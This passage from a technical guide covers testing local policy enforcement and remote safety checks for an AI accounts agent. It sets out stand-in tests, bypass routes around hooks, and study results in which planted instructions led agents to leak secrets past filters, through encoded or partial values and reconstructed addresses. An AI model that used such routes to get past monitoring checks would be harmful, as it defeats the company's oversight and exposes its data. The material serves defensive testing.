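6. Someone regularly reads a sample of the calls that the service released, and can withdraw the mark if the service's performance drops.

The fourth condition will often be easier to meet than owners expect, but checking it might also show a company that its reviewers are better than the service. An accounts manager who approves three payments a day may review each one more carefully than a developer clicking through approvals in a long coding session.

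### When a person should still decide

Some calls should still require human approval even if the service has an excellent record. The most obvious are irreversible actions that could cause a large loss, such as the 7,000-euro payment to a registered supplier. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic's own customers make similar exceptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) profiles three companies that use auto mode heavily. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health configured it not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use their own settings to block the most dangerous commands. These exceptions are more persuasive because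 Anthropic published the accounts as success stories.

A person should also make the decision when the user's request doesn't make clear what the agent may do. If a manager writes "sort out the overdue invoices", the agent could send reminders, pay the invoices or dispute them. Anthropic's analysis of its misses and the tests by Ji and colleagues both suggest that classifiers handle such requests poorly. Asking the manager what they meant would settle the question, but a more accurate harm detector might not.

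The same applies when the decision depends on facts outside the agent's records. Sometimes only someone in the company knows that a supplier has agreed to wait for payment, or that a contact left last week.

The remaining approval prompts should be worth reading. Users rejected plans far more often than single commands, so a company could ask a person to approve or reject a whole batch of payments at once, with the payees and total on one screen. Local rules would still check each payment against what the person approved. If the service takes over approving forty routine emails a day, the accounts manager might have only three payments to approve, and so have time to compare each invoice with its delivery record.

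## Testing that a remote allow cannot exceed local policy

The stricter-answer rule guarantees that a remote allow can't loosen local policy only if the installed code follows it. A mistyped file path or an overlooked default can break the guarantee without causing a visible error. To find such faults, the company can replace the safety service with a small program that returns whatever verdict the tester chooses, then count the forbidden actions that still take effect.

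### Setting up the test

The tester needs a copy of the accounts agent's runtime with the same policy, hooks and settings as the live one. The copy connects to a mock bank, mail server and supplier register, and holds no live passwords. A script replaces the model and requests a fixed list of tool calls, because a live model might never request a forbidden payment, which would leave the code that should refuse it untested. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) used a script in this way to test a gateway for infrastructure changes, and counted the changes that a mock target actually made.

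The test takes its forbidden calls from the company's local policy. They include paying the account in the grey line, adding a supplier, editing the policy, emailing a stranger, and paying a registered supplier 7,000 euros without a person's approval. Several use a tool the agent is allowed to use for other calls. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) builds all its violating test cases this way, so a checker can't catch them by the tool's name alone.

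Small variations can expose faults that obvious cases miss. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 bad calls that included extra spaces, invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and amounts of the wrong type. They exposed the NaN bug in the early version, and the corrected version refused all 48. For the accounts agent, a payment of 5,000.00 euros should go through and one of 5,000.01 should wait for a person.

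When He and Yu sent 32 copies of one approved call at the same moment, the target made only one change. The company could also test simultaneous calls by sending two payments at once that each fit within the day's limit but together exceed it. The mock bank should receive only one.

### The always-allow stand-in

For the main test, the stand-in for the safety service returns "allow" for every call. The tester runs the whole list of calls and counts the forbidden actions that take effect at the bank, the mail server and the register. The test passes only if the count is zero, because fixed rules should refuse the same call every time. Adding different calls strengthens the test much more than repeating identical ones.

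The stand-in's verdicts must pass every verification step, so each needs a signature from a test key, the right action hash and the current one-time number. Otherwise the runtime would reject the allows as forgeries, and the test would pass without exercising the code that combines the answers.

A result of zero can also mean that the test is broken. The tester should therefore check that an ordinary email to a supplier's listed contact goes out, since the service's allow is enough to release it. The tester can then remove the register check from the test copy and run the list again. This time the 4,800 euros should reach the mock bank, and the test should report a failure. Millstone and colleagues checked their tests by damaging the enforcement code. The tests caught all 23 changes that altered its behaviour.

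The company can also see from the emails that go out how much it has delegated to the service. If the stand-in can release 500 emails to listed contacts in an hour, an attacker who controls the real service can too, so the company may want a local limit on how many emails can be sent.

### Counting effects instead of decisions

A log can record the correct decision even when the agent's actions don't match it. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload a report to an approved service while exposed to planted instructions to include a secret. They measured the result from saved files and the messages the service received.

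A sandbox without network access prevented all observed harm, but only 6 of 8 harmless runs finished in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. When a program outside the sandbox was added to send approved requests, the uploads worked again, but the program also delivered the secrets because it checked only the destination. When it also refused any message containing a complete line from the secret file, all the harmless runs finished. Two attacks in the larger set still succeeded by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

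The accounts agent has the same weakness when it emails a listed contact. The tester can put a made-up price list for another supplier in the company's records and search the mock mail server for it. With the always-allow stand-in, an email containing those prices will go out because no local rule checks the text. The combining code has worked correctly, but the test shows that only the service can stop those prices from being emailed. The search should also cover encoded text, since Singh and Srinivasa's original detector missed three encoded disclosures.

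### The other stand-ins

| Stand-in | Expected result on the accounts agent | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | Every call stops, including drafts and the 900-euro payment. The accounts manager can release one exact email, but not the payment in the grey line. | A payment or an email still goes out |
| Never replies | The draft goes through, and the log marks it as unchecked. The 900-euro payment joins the queue, an urgent email waits for a person, and the supplier's web page stays closed. | The email goes out when the time limit expires |
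| Returns a malformed answer | The same as when no reply arrives | The email goes out because the code found no "deny" |
| Replays an old verdict | The runtime rejects the verdict and treats the call as unanswered | Yesterday's allow releases today's email |
| Returns an allow for different arguments | The runtime rejects the verdict and treats the call as unanswered | An allow for a payment reminder releases an email containing a price list |
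| Denies the call and puts instructions in the reason | The call stops, and the model receives only the company's own fixed sentence | The service's text appears in the next request to the model |

Besides the stand-in that never replies, the tests should include one that returns "allow" just after the deadline, and the runtime should ignore that reply. The tests for malformed answers should cover an empty reply with a successful status, an error message without a verdict, and a reply with two conflicting verdicts.

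The tests should include at least one malformed answer that crashes the code reading it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a set of local checks that deliberately lets a call through if a check crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. ScopeGate refuses the call after any error. An owner who has installed someone else's checking code may not know which it does until a test makes it crash.

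Old or mismatched test verdicts should have valid signatures. Otherwise, the runtime will reject them at the signature check, and the tester won't learn whether the later checks work.

To test the reason field, the tester should inspect the text that the runtime prepares for the model. The test fails if the planted instruction appears there, even if a particular model would have ignored it.

### Tool calls that never reach the check

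The deny-everything stand-in also helps find routes around the check. If every verdict is "deny", any payment that still reaches the mock bank either bypassed the check or ran because the code ignored the verdict.

The script has to try those routes, though. He and Yu list direct connections to the target, passwords available from a command line, remote sessions, subagents, administrators' programs and inherited access tokens. A hook in the agent runtime doesn't block any of them. From the agent's machine, the tester should try to pay through the mock bank with every credential that the runtime can reach, and the bank should refuse. None of He and Yu's three direct attempts changed anything, but they warn that this doesn't cover every program that can change a live system.

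The tester can then match each entry in the mock bank's records with one decision in the runtime's log. A payment without a matching decision has bypassed the check. Live payments need the same comparison, because someone may add a new payment route after the tests.

### Legitimate work that must still succeed

An agent that does nothing would pass every security test described so far, so the company also needs a list of calls that must succeed when the service behaves normally. The list should include the 900-euro payment, a 7,000-euro payment that a person has approved, a draft reply, an email to a listed contact and the first payment to a newly registered supplier.

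Records of real work are a good source of such calls, provided they test the rules. *TACT-Bench* (2026) replayed 116 tool calls from correct solutions to its tasks. Only 27 reached a guard, and the guard blocked none of them. By the rule of three, zero blocks in 27 calls is still consistent with a wrong-refusal rate of up to about 11%.

Old records can also show what a new policy would have stopped. *LEANGUARD* (2026) replayed runs of unprotected agents on customer-service tasks and found hundreds of calls that its rules would have denied, but only 33 of them had run and changed anything. If the company replays last month's calls, it should count the changes the new policy would have prevented separately from the calls that failed anyway.

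Both lists need another run after every change to local policy, even one that only widens a permission. *Agenra* gives an example in which an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the software searches those permissions in that order. If the owner widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent then can't delete B, but it can delete A again. Agenra includes a checker for such changes. In a test of 51 policy changes, it approved all 21 that preserved every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one.

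### What published tests of local enforcement found

Four systems described in 2026 enforce an owner's rules outside the model. ScopeGate checks each call's tool, values, amount and a key that prevents duplicate payments, and refuses any call that doesn't pass. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (Millstone and colleagues) also filters what tools return before the model receives it. Agenra tracks where values came from and how often the agent has used each permission, and properties of its core have been proved with the proof checker Lean. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call to a fixed set of facts and compares them with rules that a model drafted and a logic solver checked before deployment.

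These tests measured how well local enforcement works without an external service's verdict, so the company still has to run the always-allow test itself.

| System | Test | Bad outcomes, without → with the system | Completed work, without → with the system | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | 48 altered calls, a 40-round attack and 10 harmless calls | None of the 48 altered calls or the attack's 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded | All 10 harmless calls went through | Not reported |
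| Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement | Four models using mock business software | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% | Not measured |
| Agenra | Two models, each with 20 attacked runs per setup | 15 and 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 for both | 5 and 10 of 20 during attacks, with or without Agenra | 1.3–3.0 milliseconds for three to five calls, including the tools |
| ActGov on AgentDojo | Four models | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | 65–88% → 61–76% without an attack | No figure |
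| ActGov on AgentDyn | Four models, with tasks that require following outside instructions | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 47–77% → 43–67% without an attack | No figure |

The rates aren't comparable across systems because each test counts something different. Millstone and colleagues count a run as bad if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. Forbidden changes, the closest match to the forger's payment, fell from 5.5% of runs to none.

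Some of the drop in task completion in the test came from tasks that the policy was meant to stop. Agents completed none of the 12 tasks that the policy denied or held for a decision. Their completion rate was 90% on the five tasks it left unchanged and 72% on the 54 where it altered the exchange. The share of runs that finished permitted work without a leak or a forbidden change rose from 22% to 59%.

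A guard written by hand for the Agenra paper stopped the same attacks as Agenra did. That is encouraging for a company with a short list of simple rules. Attacks disrupted the agents' work equally in every setup, so blocking a bad call doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its original task.

With ActGov, agents completed fewer tasks when the work was unfamiliar. When Zhang and colleagues used rules developed for AgentDojo on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but in runs without an attack, agents completed 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn. The owner therefore needs to know the task completion rate to interpret an attack rate of zero.

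Only the Agenra test provides a useful figure for delay. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement adds no model calls, but its proxy still takes some time. Zhang and colleagues describe ActGov as fast but give no measurement, and ActGov uses a model to establish some of its facts.

#### What the tests assume and leave out

All four systems rely on the owner having set up the policy and records correctly. Mellafe Zuvic explicitly excludes poisoned allowlists, policy that changes during a session, and policy that the software fetches over a connection the model can reach. If a forger persuades someone in accounts to register a new bank account, the payment will pass every local check. The tester can at least have the script use every tool that writes data in an attempt to change the register, the policy file and the policy's address. Comparing fingerprints of the policy from before and after each run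 will reveal a successful change.

A local policy may also lack a rule it needs. Agenra's first policy for sending reports required the content to be public, but didn't require it to come from the approved step that removes private fields. No live attack exploited this gap. Replaying recorded calls revealed it, because the policy wrongly permitted five of them. With the missing rule added, the policy refused all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways to deliver the report.

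For some calls, ActGov relies on a model to read untrusted text and decide where an argument came from. An instruction planted in that text might influence the model's answer, and the fixed rules would then reach the wrong decision from a false fact. The accounts agent's supplier register avoids this problem because no model decides who is on it.

Software that runs after the check can also undo a correct decision. In 116 of the trials by Millstone and colleagues, a fault in the mock software mishandled searches that the proxy had restricted, and 65 of those searches became broader than the policy allowed. Excluding those trials barely changed the overall result, but the fault is a good reason to repeat the accounts agent's tests in the bank's own test environment.

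Finally, a model can sometimes infer what a filter has removed. In four runs, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that it had never received. It had reconstructed the address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format.

### What to log, and what disagreement can indicate

For each live tool call, the runtime should log the local answer, the service's answer or the reason none arrived, the final decision, and the version of each policy. Staff can't tell from the final decision alone whether local policy or the service stopped a call. The log should also include the action hash and the tool's result, so staff can match entries with the bank's records.

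*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes similar records for a system that checks messages to and from Uber's customer-facing agents. The system's routine statistics leave out message text. Staff keep limited samples for investigations and delete them after a set period. An accounts department would want the same restriction, because its log could otherwise hold a second copy of its suppliers' bank details.

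The company should track both the share of locally allowed calls that the service denies and the share of locally denied calls that it allows. To measure the second rate, the runtime has to send the service some calls that local policy has denied. Made-up calls are better for this than real ones because sending them discloses nothing.

Suppose local policy allows 9,000 calls a day and the service denies 36 of them on average, a rate of 0.4%. If the denials are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √36 = 6, so roughly 95% of days should have between 24 and 48 denials. A day with 90 would need an explanation. In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups, so the company should base its normal range on several weeks of its own records.

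A rise in remote denials may mean that an attack has begun, the vendor has updated its detector, or the agent has started a new kind of work. The policy version can reveal an update, and denials clustered around one supplier's invoices suggest planted text. A sudden fall may mean that the service has been compromised or is only logging, but it can also happen when a new local rule stops the same calls before they reach the service. A test call that the service normally refuses can help distinguish these causes.

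When the service allows a call that local policy denies, it is usually because the service checks for harm, not authority, as with the plumber's genuine invoice. A rise in these cases may only mean that staff have fallen behind in registering suppliers. If the service starts allowing forged invoices it used to catch, though, attackers may have found wording that passes. The register still blocks those payments, but emails that need only the service's allow are now at risk, so the company should have a person approve them until it understands the change.

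Pal and colleagues warn that a disagreement rate isn't an error rate, because either side may be wrong. They have people review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Sampling agreements matters for the accounts agent too, since local policy and the service could both allow a registered supplier's bill for goods that never arrived. Pal and colleagues also run each new policy on a sample of live traffic before it can affect any decision. The company could do the same with a new version of its rules and investigate every call where the old and new versions give different decisions.
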